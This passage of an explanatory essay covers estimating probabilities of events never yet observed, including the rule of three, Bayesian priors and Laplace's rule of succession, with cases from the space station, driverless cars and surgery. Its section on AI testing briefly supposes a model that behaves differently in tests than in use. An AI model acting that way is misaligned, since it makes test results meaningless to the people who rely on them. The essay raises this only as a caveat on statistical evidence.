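# Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Yet Occurred

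## What a record without a single occurrence can show

Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened is a standard problem in statistics and risk analysis. It arises when people have to plan for events such as a side effect that no patient has yet had, a fatal crash at an airline with a perfect record, a nuclear exchange, or a first catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), call it a zero-numerator problem, because the usual estimate divides occurrences by opportunities and the number of occurrences is zero. Very short records raise a similar difficulty. Gelman, in *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred* (2005), discusses the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election. Fifty-odd elections are too few to measure it, and political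 scientists and economists had often calculated it from theory alone.

Crews have lived aboard the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA to Bring ISS Crew Home Early*. By November 2010, the station had gone ten years without a medical evacuation. If each year counts as one opportunity, the observed frequency was 0/10, or zero. Using that figure as a forecast meant predicting that no evacuation would ever take place. In January 2026, four astronauts came home more than a month early in the station's first medical evacuation because one of them needed a doctor, as Dunn reported in *NASA sends 4 astronauts back to Earth in first medical evacuation* (2026).

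NASA had estimated the risk by simulation instead of relying on the frequency. *Quantification of Medical Risk on the International Space Station* (Walton and Kerstman, 2020) describes the agency's Integrated Medical Model, which simulates medical events in flight and estimates the probability of an evacuation. The flight data that NASA used to check the model contained no evacuations, so the estimate had to come from the medical conditions that might lead to one. James Polk, NASA's chief health and medical officer, said that many models had predicted an evacuation every three years, according to FOX Weather's *NASA returning SpaceX Crew-11 early after astronaut medical issue*. That rate looks too high, though the frequency was plainly too low as a forecast.

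Dividing occurrences by opportunities estimates a probability well when there are many occurrences and worse as they become fewer, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* explains. With no occurrences, the estimate is zero whether the event is impossible or just uncommon. The error also affects any calculation that uses the estimate. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) deals with sudden disconnections, or trips, of the sources that feed a power grid. Some sources had no trips in a four-year window, and a rate of zero would remove them from the risk calculation however large they were. The paper calls this "a physically unreasonable outcome".

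### The probability of a clean record

A trial is one opportunity for the event to happen. It may be a year, a flight, a patient or, in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a demand on a system that might fail. The choice of trial determines which probability is being estimated. Cook, in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, uses the example of a proofreader who has found no typing errors. A reader objected that 200 clean sentences seemed to support the same figure as 200 clean pages. Cook agreed, but replied that one figure is the chance of an error in a sentence and the other is the chance of an error on a page.

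Exposure is the total amount of opportunity observed, measured in years, uses, miles or another unit. When the event could happen at any moment, the natural measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 0.1 per year, the chance in any short interval is about 0.1 times the interval's length in years, so the chance in one day is about 0.03%.

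Suppose that every trial carries the same chance p and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through one trial without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)^n.

For continuous time, cut a period of T years into m equal slices. With a constant hazard rate r, each slice carries a chance of about rT/m, so the chance of passing through all of them is (1 − rT/m)^m. As the slices become thinner this expression approaches

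exp(−rT),

where exp is the exponential function. Statisticians call either formula the likelihood of the clean record when they hold the record fixed and let p or r vary. The table gives its value for four possible yearly chances.

| Chance of the event in a year | Probability of 10 clean years | Probability of 25 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% |
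| 10% | 35% | 7% |

The method of maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable, estimates the chance as 0/10, or zero. But the data favor zero only weakly. Ten years without an occurrence are about one and a half times as probable at a chance of 1% a year as at 5%, and even at 10% a year they happen about a third of the time. Twenty-five years without an occurrence distinguish these values better, but 5% a year remains quite plausible.

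NASA's models fit the record less well. At one evacuation every three years, the probability of ten years without one is exp(−10/3), or about 4%, and the probability of twenty-five is about 1 in 4,000. A constant rate that high is very hard to reconcile with the absence of evacuations. This comparison slightly overstates the mismatch, because NASA described the predicted outcome as a "potential need for evacuation", and a crew may need to leave but not do so.

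Hundreds of trials without an event can also mislead. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule under which an experimenter stops after 299 trials in a row without the event and treats its chance as practically zero. The threshold is 299 because an event with a 1% chance per trial has less than a 5% chance of not occurring in that many trials. If the true chance is 0.5%, the probability of no occurrence in 299 trials is about 22%. It falls to 0.7% after 1,000 trials.

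How much a record without an occurrence can show depends on the exposure multiplied by the rate one is worried about. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), put the death rate on US roads at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had no deaths over that distance almost 99% of the time, so the record was almost no evidence that the cars were safer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one.

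All this arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and the chance is constant. Another of Cook's readers pointed out that a book can easily break both assumptions. If the early chapters were edited more than the late ones, clean early pages are a poor guide to the rest. If errors cluster, twenty pages provide less information than twenty independent trials would.

### Prior and posterior

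The likelihood ranks the possible rates by how well they fit the record, but it does not give the probability of any of them. A forecaster also needs a prior, which is the probability given to each possible rate before taking the record into account. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each rate after taking the record into account. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the record at that rate, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one.

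A forecaster in 2000 might have thought that the yearly chance of an evacuation was 1%, 5% or 10%, and given each rate a probability of one third. The probability of ten years without an evacuation is 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35 at the three rates. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure and rescaling so that they sum to 100% gives posteriors of 49%, 32% and 19%. The average yearly chance falls only from 5.3% to 4.0%. A forecaster who had started out certain that the rate was zero would have had no way to update that belief, or to account for the evacuation in January 2026.

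In practice, the chance per trial, p, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, not just at three values. The usual prior for it is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). A record of n trials without the event multiplies this density by (1 − p)^n, which only raises the second exponent, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n) and the mean falls to a/(a + b + n). If the event occurs s times in the n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). Winkler and colleagues interpret a and b as imaginary past experience, with a Beta(a, b) prior carrying the same information as having seen a occurrences in a + b trials.

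The gamma distribution serves the same purpose for a hazard rate, which can exceed 1. Gamma(α, β) has a density proportional to r^(α−1) × exp(−βr) and a mean of α/β. After s events in T years, it becomes Gamma(α + s, β + T), with a mean of (α + s)/(β + T). *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* applies this update to the power grid. One cable link had 53 recorded trips, so its estimate comes almost entirely from the data. Wind farms had no recorded trips, and their estimate comes mostly from the prior. Because that estimate is still above zero, they stay in the calculation.

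That dependence on the prior causes much of the disagreement about clean records. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) warns that with no observed events the posterior estimate is highly sensitive to the choice of prior. After n trials with no occurrences, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), and the numerator, a, comes entirely from the prior. If two forecasters' values of a differ by a factor of ten, their estimates will still differ by about a factor of ten after a long clean record, although both estimates fall as clean trials accumulate.

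### Three different questions

People who ask what a clean record implies may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can lie far apart.

A record without a single occurrence can show how high the event's rate could be without making the record surprising. The answer depends on how improbable a record must be to count as surprising. If the threshold is a 5% probability, the limit for ten years without an occurrence is the annual probability p at which (1 − p)^10 equals 0.05, which is about 26%. The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same figure. The calculation gives no reason to think the true rate is near this limit, so the limit is not a forecast.

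Another question is which single estimate of the rate is best, and the answer depends on what "best" means. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, takes zero as the best estimate of the proportion and puts a confidence interval around it, since an event that nobody has seen yet may still occur. A Bayesian would more often report the posterior mean, which was 4.0% a year for the forecaster with three candidate rates.

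The last quantity is the probability that the event occurs within a stated period, and most practical decisions depend on it. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 1 − exp(−0.1 × 10), or 63%. Multiplying the rate by ten years gives the expected number of events, which is 1. The chance of at least one event is below 100% because some decades will have two or three events and others will have none.

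Uncertainty about the rate changes the answer again. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 per year. The average is still 0.1, but the ten-year chance is about 10% in one case and 85% in the other, which averages to 47%. Putting the average rate into the formula overstates the risk, so the correct method is to calculate the ten-year chance for each possible rate and then average the results. This problem doesn't arise for a single trial, where the posterior mean is exactly the chance that the event happens next time.

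Winkler and colleagues came to the subject when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders. She was the first to do so, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000, so the probability that Casey had it depended heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. The observed rate was zero, which would make the disorder certain, while the highest rate compatible with the record, about 1 in 4,300, would put the probability below 2%. Winkler and colleagues argued for using the chance of a false alarm on this one test, which is the posterior mean. They had set a prior of Beta(1, 999) from medical advice and what they knew of the test, and the clean record changed it to Beta(1, 13,999). The mean of that distribution, 1 in 14,000, gave a 5.3% probability that Casey was ill.

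### Five views of a clean record

The formulas above are undisputed, but there are five main views on what else a forecaster may use with them. On the strictest view, a record without an occurrence supports only an upper limit on the rate. On the second, the forecaster starts with an ignorance prior, which is meant to express no knowledge of the rate, and updates it on the record. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic example. On the third, the forecaster treats the age of the process as the evidence, so the forecast for something that has lasted T years without the event depends only on T. On the fourth, the forecaster takes a starting probability from comparable cases and lowers it in light of the clean record. On the fifth, ignorance doesn't justify any single number, so the forecaster uses a range of probabilities or a set of priors.

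These views differ on several questions of fact and method, most of which the space station raises. The trial might be a year, a mission or a single astronaut's stay. Counting might start in November 2000, or with NASA's first human flights, which would make the clean record 65 years long by Dunn's count. Including Soviet flights would make the record shorter and no longer clean, because an ill cosmonaut came home early from the Salyut 7 station in 1985. Forecasters also disagree about whether long survival is a reason to expect more of it, and about how much weight to give old exposure when the hazard may have changed since. The station does not raise the remaining question, because people would survive an evacuation and could record it. That question is what a clean record shows when the event would leave no one alive to observe any other kind.

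## First view: state an upper limit

In June 2013, the Canadian broadcaster CBC aired a dispute over the joints of an onshore gas pipeline. One side called their safety "absolute" because no joint at the site had ever failed. The other replied that the risk might be very small but could never be zero. In response to this exchange, Breitung and Maes (2015) asked in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* how small one can reasonably take the risk to be, and with what confidence. On the strictest view, a record with no failures can show only the highest failure rate that is still plausible, and any lower estimate has to draw on something other than the record.

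Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this case to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler and colleagues recount their example of a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, while 167 patients have received a new agent without a serious reaction. The standard agent would also have a 78% chance of causing none in 167 patients, so this result is only weak evidence that the new one is safer. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's upper limit for the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent.

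Eypasch and colleagues (1995) made the same argument to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died or even had complications. Eypasch and colleagues examined well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. No patient in these series lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the series. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix, and Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to say so based on a single series. They added that a small series gives a high limit because it has too few operations to rule out much risk, not because the operation was more dangerous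 there.

### Deriving the rule of three

The probability of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the rule of three, 3/n.

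| Trials without the event | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The shortcut always overestimates the upper limit, but the error soon becomes too small to matter as the number of trials grows. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 trials.

For continuous exposure, the probability of no events in time T at a constant rate r is exp(−rT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 2.996/T, which statisticians call the Poisson bound. Ten years without an event give an upper limit of 0.30 per year on the hazard rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in a year is 25.9%, the same as the exact bound for ten yearly trials.

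Changing the confidence level changes only the multiplier, which is −ln(1 − C) for a confidence level C. The multiplier is 0.69 at 50%, 1.39 at 75%, 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%, so the 99% limit is more than six times the 50% limit. Car makers sometimes use the 50% level for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock. Quigley and Revie (2011) note in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* that explosives testers use it too.

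Software often produces a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no events, the lower end is zero and cannot be wrong, so only the 2.5% at the upper end applies. Breitung and Maes point out that the interval is therefore wider than necessary. Its multiplier is 3.69, and its actual confidence level is 97.5%.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% means that, over many repeated samples, the limit falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. The derivation doesn't show that a surgeon with 300 clean operations has a 95% probability of a risk below 1%. If the surgeon's true risk is 2%, a run of 300 clean operations has a probability of only 0.2%, but the 1% limit is wrong whenever it happens. If the true risk is 0.5%, the limit is right every time. Kalra and Paddock explain that statisticians speak of confidence instead of probability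 because, once the data are in, the interval either contains the true rate or does not.

Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior. In *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997), Jovanovic and Levy showed that with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, 95% of the posterior lies below about 3/(n + 1). For the contrast agent this gives 1.79%, against 1.80% from the rule of three. The surgeon's reading is therefore almost exactly right for someone who starts from a uniform prior. But before seeing any data, that person must have thought the operation as likely as not to injure more than half of all patients. For priors that favor low rates, Jovanovic and Levy also derived a version that uses a Beta(1, b) prior. The limit becomes 3/(n + b), as if the forecaster had seen b more trials without the event.

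Quigley and Revie question what the 95% means if analysts use this method only when they have seen no events. A confidence level describes a method whose result varies with the data, but here the result is always 3/n, which the analysts could have written down before the test began. They can avoid this problem by committing beforehand to one method for every possible number of events. For example, the 95% Poisson upper limit is 3.00/n for no events, 4.74/n for one, 6.30/n for two and 7.75/n for three.

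### The mileage of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock get their figure of 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence, by dividing 3.00 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence and rises to about 420 million at 99%. These are minimum distances, since one death along the way would raise the 95% figure to about 435 million. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would show a lower injury rate than that of human drivers.

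Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. With no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would have been 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another empty Waymo, and a second car then ran over the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). With two deaths, the limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

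Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by someone else. But the human death rate includes crashes regardless of who was to blame, so it would be unfair to leave the Tempe death out of Waymo's total on the grounds that the car was not to blame. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

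Crashes that cause serious injury or death are common enough to test. Waymo had none in three of its five service areas. The table shows the 95% upper limit for each of those areas next to the local human rate, in crashes per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
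| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there. Austin's upper limit is just below the human rate, but the upper end of a two-sided interval would be just above it. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time, so the record there is only weak evidence that the cars are safer.

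For more frequent crashes, analysts can compare rates directly and don't need a bound for zero events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

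### Clean test runs of an AI model

The same formula applies to tests of an AI model. If a developer sees no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% per run. If people then use the model a million times a day, that limit allows about 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure per million uses takes about 3 million clean runs. In general, the developer needs about three times as many clean test runs as planned uses to limit the expected number of failures to one.

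These figures assume that each run is an independent draw from the situations the model will encounter in use. Suppose that the 1,000 runs consist of 100 prompts tried ten times each, and that whether the model fails depends only on the prompt. The developer then has only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3%. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the true rate after 1,000 runs with no detected failures is 0.6%. And if the model behaves differently in tests than in use, the limit applies only to its failure rate in tests.

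### Using the limit in later decisions

Winkler and colleagues object that people usually go on to use the limit in further calculations, where a cautious input can produce an incautious result. In the case of the newborn Casey, assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate cut the estimated probability of illness from 5.3% to 1.8%, whereas anyone worried about missing a sick child would rather overestimate that probability. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should report the whole posterior distribution rather than a deliberately cautious estimate.

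They also think that the limit leaves out useful knowledge. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, which was the old agent's risk, and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean was 0.022%, and 95% of the posterior lay below 0.11%. The rule of three gives a limit sixteen times as high.

Defenders of the limit can reply that it needs no prior. Its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is, so a manufacturer and a regulator can both accept it even if they would never agree on a prior. A prior can also mislead, as the contrast agent example shows. The beta distribution that matches Winkler and colleagues' two judgments puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, which is a much stronger claim than either judgment. If the new agent's true risk were 0.5%, over three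 times that of the old one, there would still be a 43% chance of seeing no events in 167 patients. The posterior would then put 95% probability on a risk below 0.11%, while the rule of three's limit of 1.8% would correctly be above the true risk.

The limit therefore suits decisions that depend on whether a risk could exceed some threshold, such as whether to approve a drug. It is a poor substitute for an estimate. Quigley and Revie, who wanted an estimate that needed no prior, derived 1/(2.5n), which is less than a seventh of 3/n. Breitung and Maes describe how too much caution can misdirect repairs. Some analysts treat a clean record as if it contained one failure, so a component that has never failed gets the same estimate as one that has failed once, and the operator may spend money on the wrong one.

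### Dependent trials, stopping and selection

The limit is too low when the trials are not independent. 300 operations by one surgeon are closer to one trial than to 300 as evidence about surgeons in general. Road deaths are not independent either, because one crash can kill several people. The website Driverless Future argues that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. Its figures for US roads are 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, so counting crashes would raise the required mileage by about 9%.

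Driverless cars share software, so one flaw can affect a whole fleet. Waymo's total mileage also combines several versions of its software and hardware. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety researchers, concedes that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best-case check. If a safety claim would need more miles than a company has driven, even when every mile counts in full, the claim is too optimistic.

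The rule for ending a test can also matter, though some rules do no harm. *Another rule of three, this one in statistics*, from Decision Science News, describes a simulated production line where inspectors test items until they find a defect, then set the upper limit on the defect rate at 3/n, where n is the number of good items before the defect. The limit was at or above the true rate about 95% of the time, and over 99.7% of the time when the inspectors stopped halfway to the first defect.

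Restarting the count after each failure, however, can produce a limit below the true rate. A system that fails in 2% of runs will eventually complete 300 in a row without a failure, after about 21,000 runs on average. A developer who reports only those 300 would claim a limit of 1%, half the true rate. With automated tests, 21,000 runs may take little effort.

Choosing only a crash-free part of a larger record has the same effect. Suppose a company operates in 20 cities and its true crash rate would produce an average of three serious crashes in each. The chance that at least one city has none is 64%, and the limit from that city alone would be slightly below the true rate. Deciding what to count before looking at the results, and then reporting all of it, guards against this. A full record can also give a lower limit than a crash-free part of it. Waymo's published rates imply about three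 crashes with a serious injury or death across its five areas, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a limit of 0.029 per million miles, lower than the 0.045 from Los Angeles alone, which had no such crashes.

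## Second view: start from ignorance and update

Suppose that in November 2010 an insurer needed a single probability to price cover against a medical evacuation from the space station in the coming year. The observed frequency of zero would make the cover free, and the upper limit of 26% would make it very expensive. On the second view, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the event can calculate a probability by starting with an ignorance prior and updating it with the record. The best-known version of this method, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774, gives 1/12, or 8.3%.

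The argument for this view rests on symmetry. Someone who knows nothing about the chance of an event has no reason to favor a value between 10% and 20% over one between 60% and 70%, so ranges of equal width get equal probability. This is the uniform prior, which Bayes' rule then updates with the observed record. Two forecasters with the same record get the same answer, and neither has to defend a personal opinion about the rate. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) reached a similar position from physics, where a detector may count no events at all. Semkow found no acceptable way to handle a zero count in classical statistics and concluded that the problem needs a Bayesian treatment.

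### Deriving the rule of succession

Let p be the chance of the event on each trial. The uniform prior has a density of 1 for every p between 0 and 1. After n trials without the event, Bayes' rule multiplies that density by the likelihood, (1 − p)^n. The area under the resulting curve is

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

Dividing by this area makes the total probability one again, so the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance of the event on the next trial is the mean of p under this density:

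∫ p × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

To check the integral, we can write p as 1 − (1 − p), which gives 1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2). If the event has happened s times in the n trials, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the rule of succession. This is the frequency the forecaster would have observed with two extra trials, one with the event and one without.

Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the problem appeared in 1764, after his death, pictured balls rolling across a table. His picture gives the same result without calculus. The first ball stops at some distance from the left edge, and that distance, as a fraction of the table's width, is the unknown p. Each later ball is a trial, and the event happens if the ball stops to the left of the first one. After n trials without the event, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls. The next ball is equally likely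 to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, and only one is to the left of the first ball, so the probability of the event on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

For a longer forecast, the chances of staying clean multiply. The chance that the next m trials are all clean is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × ... × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After ten years without an event, the chance of ten more such years is 11/21, so the chance of at least one event in the next decade is 48%. Holding the yearly chance at 1/12 throughout that decade would give 58%, which is too high.

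Laplace's result also holds when the number of trials is limited, although his derivation assumes it is unlimited. Suppose an airline buys 40 engines, inspects ten at random and finds no defects. If every possible number of defective engines from 0 to 40 was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh is defective is again 1/12. The same would be true for a batch of 400. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces this result to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. Several people rediscovered it, including the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918.

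The rule is weakest at the start of a record, because it gives a probability of 1/2 before any trials. Applied to the space station in November 2000, it would have put the chance of an evacuation in the first year at 50%, and the chance of 25 years without one at only 1/26, or about 4%. By November 2025, its estimate for the next year had fallen to 1/27, or 3.7%, which is much more reasonable.

### The sunrise problem

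The most famous use of the rule concerns whether the sun will rise tomorrow. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called the next sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous, even though experience is our only assurance of it. Zabell dates Bayes's first results to between 1746 and 1749, and suggests that a book Hume published in 1748 prompted them. Richard Price, the friend who published Bayes's essay, added an appendix in which he imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set for the first time. Each return of the sun gives this person more reason to expect another, but never makes the next one certain.

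In 1814, Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. Zabell thinks Laplace may have suffered more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote. But the critics usually left out his next sentence, in which he said that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. He meant the odds only for a person who knew nothing except that the sun had risen on all those days.

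Augustus De Morgan, who popularized Laplace's work in England, said that such probabilities are minimum values, which other knowledge may increase. That is true of sunrises, but other knowledge can also lower the probability that a run of successes will continue. A mechanic who finds a crack in a wing should put the chance of failure on the next flight well above 1/(n + 2), however many safe flights the aircraft has made.

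Zabell gives another reason why the rule does not suit sunrises. The derivation treats trials as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how many times the event happens, not on when. If sunrises were exchangeable, "no sunrise tomorrow, then one the day after" would be as probable as "a sunrise tomorrow, then none the day after". Most people would find the first far less likely, because whatever stopped the sun from rising tomorrow would probably stop it the next day too.

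### Three ignorance priors and ten clean trials

Statisticians who accept this approach still disagree about which prior expresses ignorance. The three usual candidates are beta distributions with equal parameters, Beta(a, a). After n trials without the event, the probability that it occurs on the next trial is a/(n + 2a).

| Prior | Distribution | Next trial, after 10 clean | Next trial, after 100 clean | 95% of the posterior lies below, after 10 clean |
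|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 1) | 1/12 = 8.3% | 0.98% | 23.8% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5/11 = 4.5% | 0.50% | 17.1% |
| Haldane | Beta(0, 0) | 0, as a limit | 0, as a limit | 0, as a limit |

Besides the symmetry between rates, the uniform prior can be justified by its predictions. It implies that before n trials, every possible number of events from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). Someone can hold this view of the outcomes without having any opinion about an unseen chance p. Geisser (1984) argues in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials* that a reasonable prior for the observations also determines the prior for p, and that the resulting prior is uniform.

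The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that did not depend on how the forecaster expresses the chance, p, that the event happens on a given trial. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about p², the chance that the event happens on both of the next two trials. A uniform prior for p gives a 50% probability that p is below one half. A uniform prior for p² gives 25%, because p is below one half exactly when p² is below one quarter. Using a uniform prior to express ignorance about one quantity therefore implies an opinion about the other, and changing the unit of time has a similar effect.

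Jeffreys solved this by making the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well a trial distinguishes p from nearby values. For a single trial the information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the density is proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Rewriting the problem in terms of p² changes the density and the square root of the information by the same factor, so the forecasts are the same on either scale.

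The third prior, Beta(0, 0), is named after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. It contains no imaginary past trials, so its posterior mean is the observed frequency. It fails when the event has never happened, even though it seems ideal for expressing ignorance. The density near p = 0 is proportional to 1/p, which has an infinite area, and multiplying by (1 − p)^n does not make that area finite, so no valid posterior exists. The zero in the table is only the value that the forecast approaches as a shrinks toward zero.

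Priors close to Haldane's are valid but lead to extreme conclusions. With Beta(0.01, 0.01), one trial without the event gives an 87% probability that p is below one in a million. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, objects that nobody would accept such a conclusion from a single trial, although the literature often presents these priors as noninformative.

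Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, examined the case of zero events. Kerman reports that they criticized priors with either parameter below 1, especially one close to zero, and showed by example that such priors can influence the posterior too much. The density of these priors rises without limit toward p = 0, where the likelihood of a clean record is also highest, so the prior exaggerates what the data show. The criticism applies to the Jeffreys prior as well as Haldane's. Their later paper, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), supported the uniform prior as the best of the noninformative candidates.

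Kerman thinks the uniform prior errs in the other direction. If the event has happened once in many trials, the uniform prior puts 74% of the posterior above the observed frequency. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which puts close to half on each side. After ten trials without the event, this prior gives a 3.1% probability that it happens on the next one. But Kerman chose the prior for how it behaves when the event has happened at least once. When the event has never happened, Kerman concedes, the results are essentially arbitrary unless the forecaster is willing to treat the prior as real information.

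Winkler and colleagues go further and say that these priors are not really noninformative when the event has never occurred, because they give such different forecasts. Haldane's prior aside, though, the differences are moderate. The uniform forecast stays at about twice the Jeffreys forecast however long the record gets, and a factor of two is tolerable for many decisions. A more serious problem is that all these priors put half their probability on chances above 50%. Almost nobody thinks plane crashes or nuclear war are that likely. A forecaster who has data on past cases can use a prior based on them instead.

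### A prior probability for "never"

The uniform prior also implies that the event is certain to happen eventually, however long the clean record, which is odd for an event that may be impossible. The chance that the next m trials are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls toward zero as m grows. With Laplace's figures, the probability that the sun rises every day for another 4,000 years is 56%.

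This happens because the uniform prior spreads probability over infinitely many values of p, so the single value p = 0 gets a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. De Morgan accepted this consequence and argued that no finite experience can show that the future will match the past forever. Zabell calls that defense "stonewalling". The defense is reasonable for accidents, but much less so for laws of nature or mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it for about 2 × 10^18 consecutive even numbers. Laplace's rule would still give only a 50% chance that the next 2 × 10^18 all conform.

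The solution is to treat "never" as a separate hypothesis with its own prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2017) credits the idea to three articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. Haldane used it to build a specific prior in 1932, which is quite different from the Beta(0, 0) prior that bears his name. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) works out the forecasts that follow from the 1932 prior.

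Haldane's version can start with a probability of one half that the event never happens. The other half goes to the hypothesis that it sometimes happens, with a uniform prior for p. Now suppose that ten trials pass without it. If the event never happens, the probability of that record is 1. If it sometimes happens, the probability is the area calculated above, 1/(n + 1), or 1/11. The posterior probability of "never" is therefore

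(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/11) = 11/12, or 92%.

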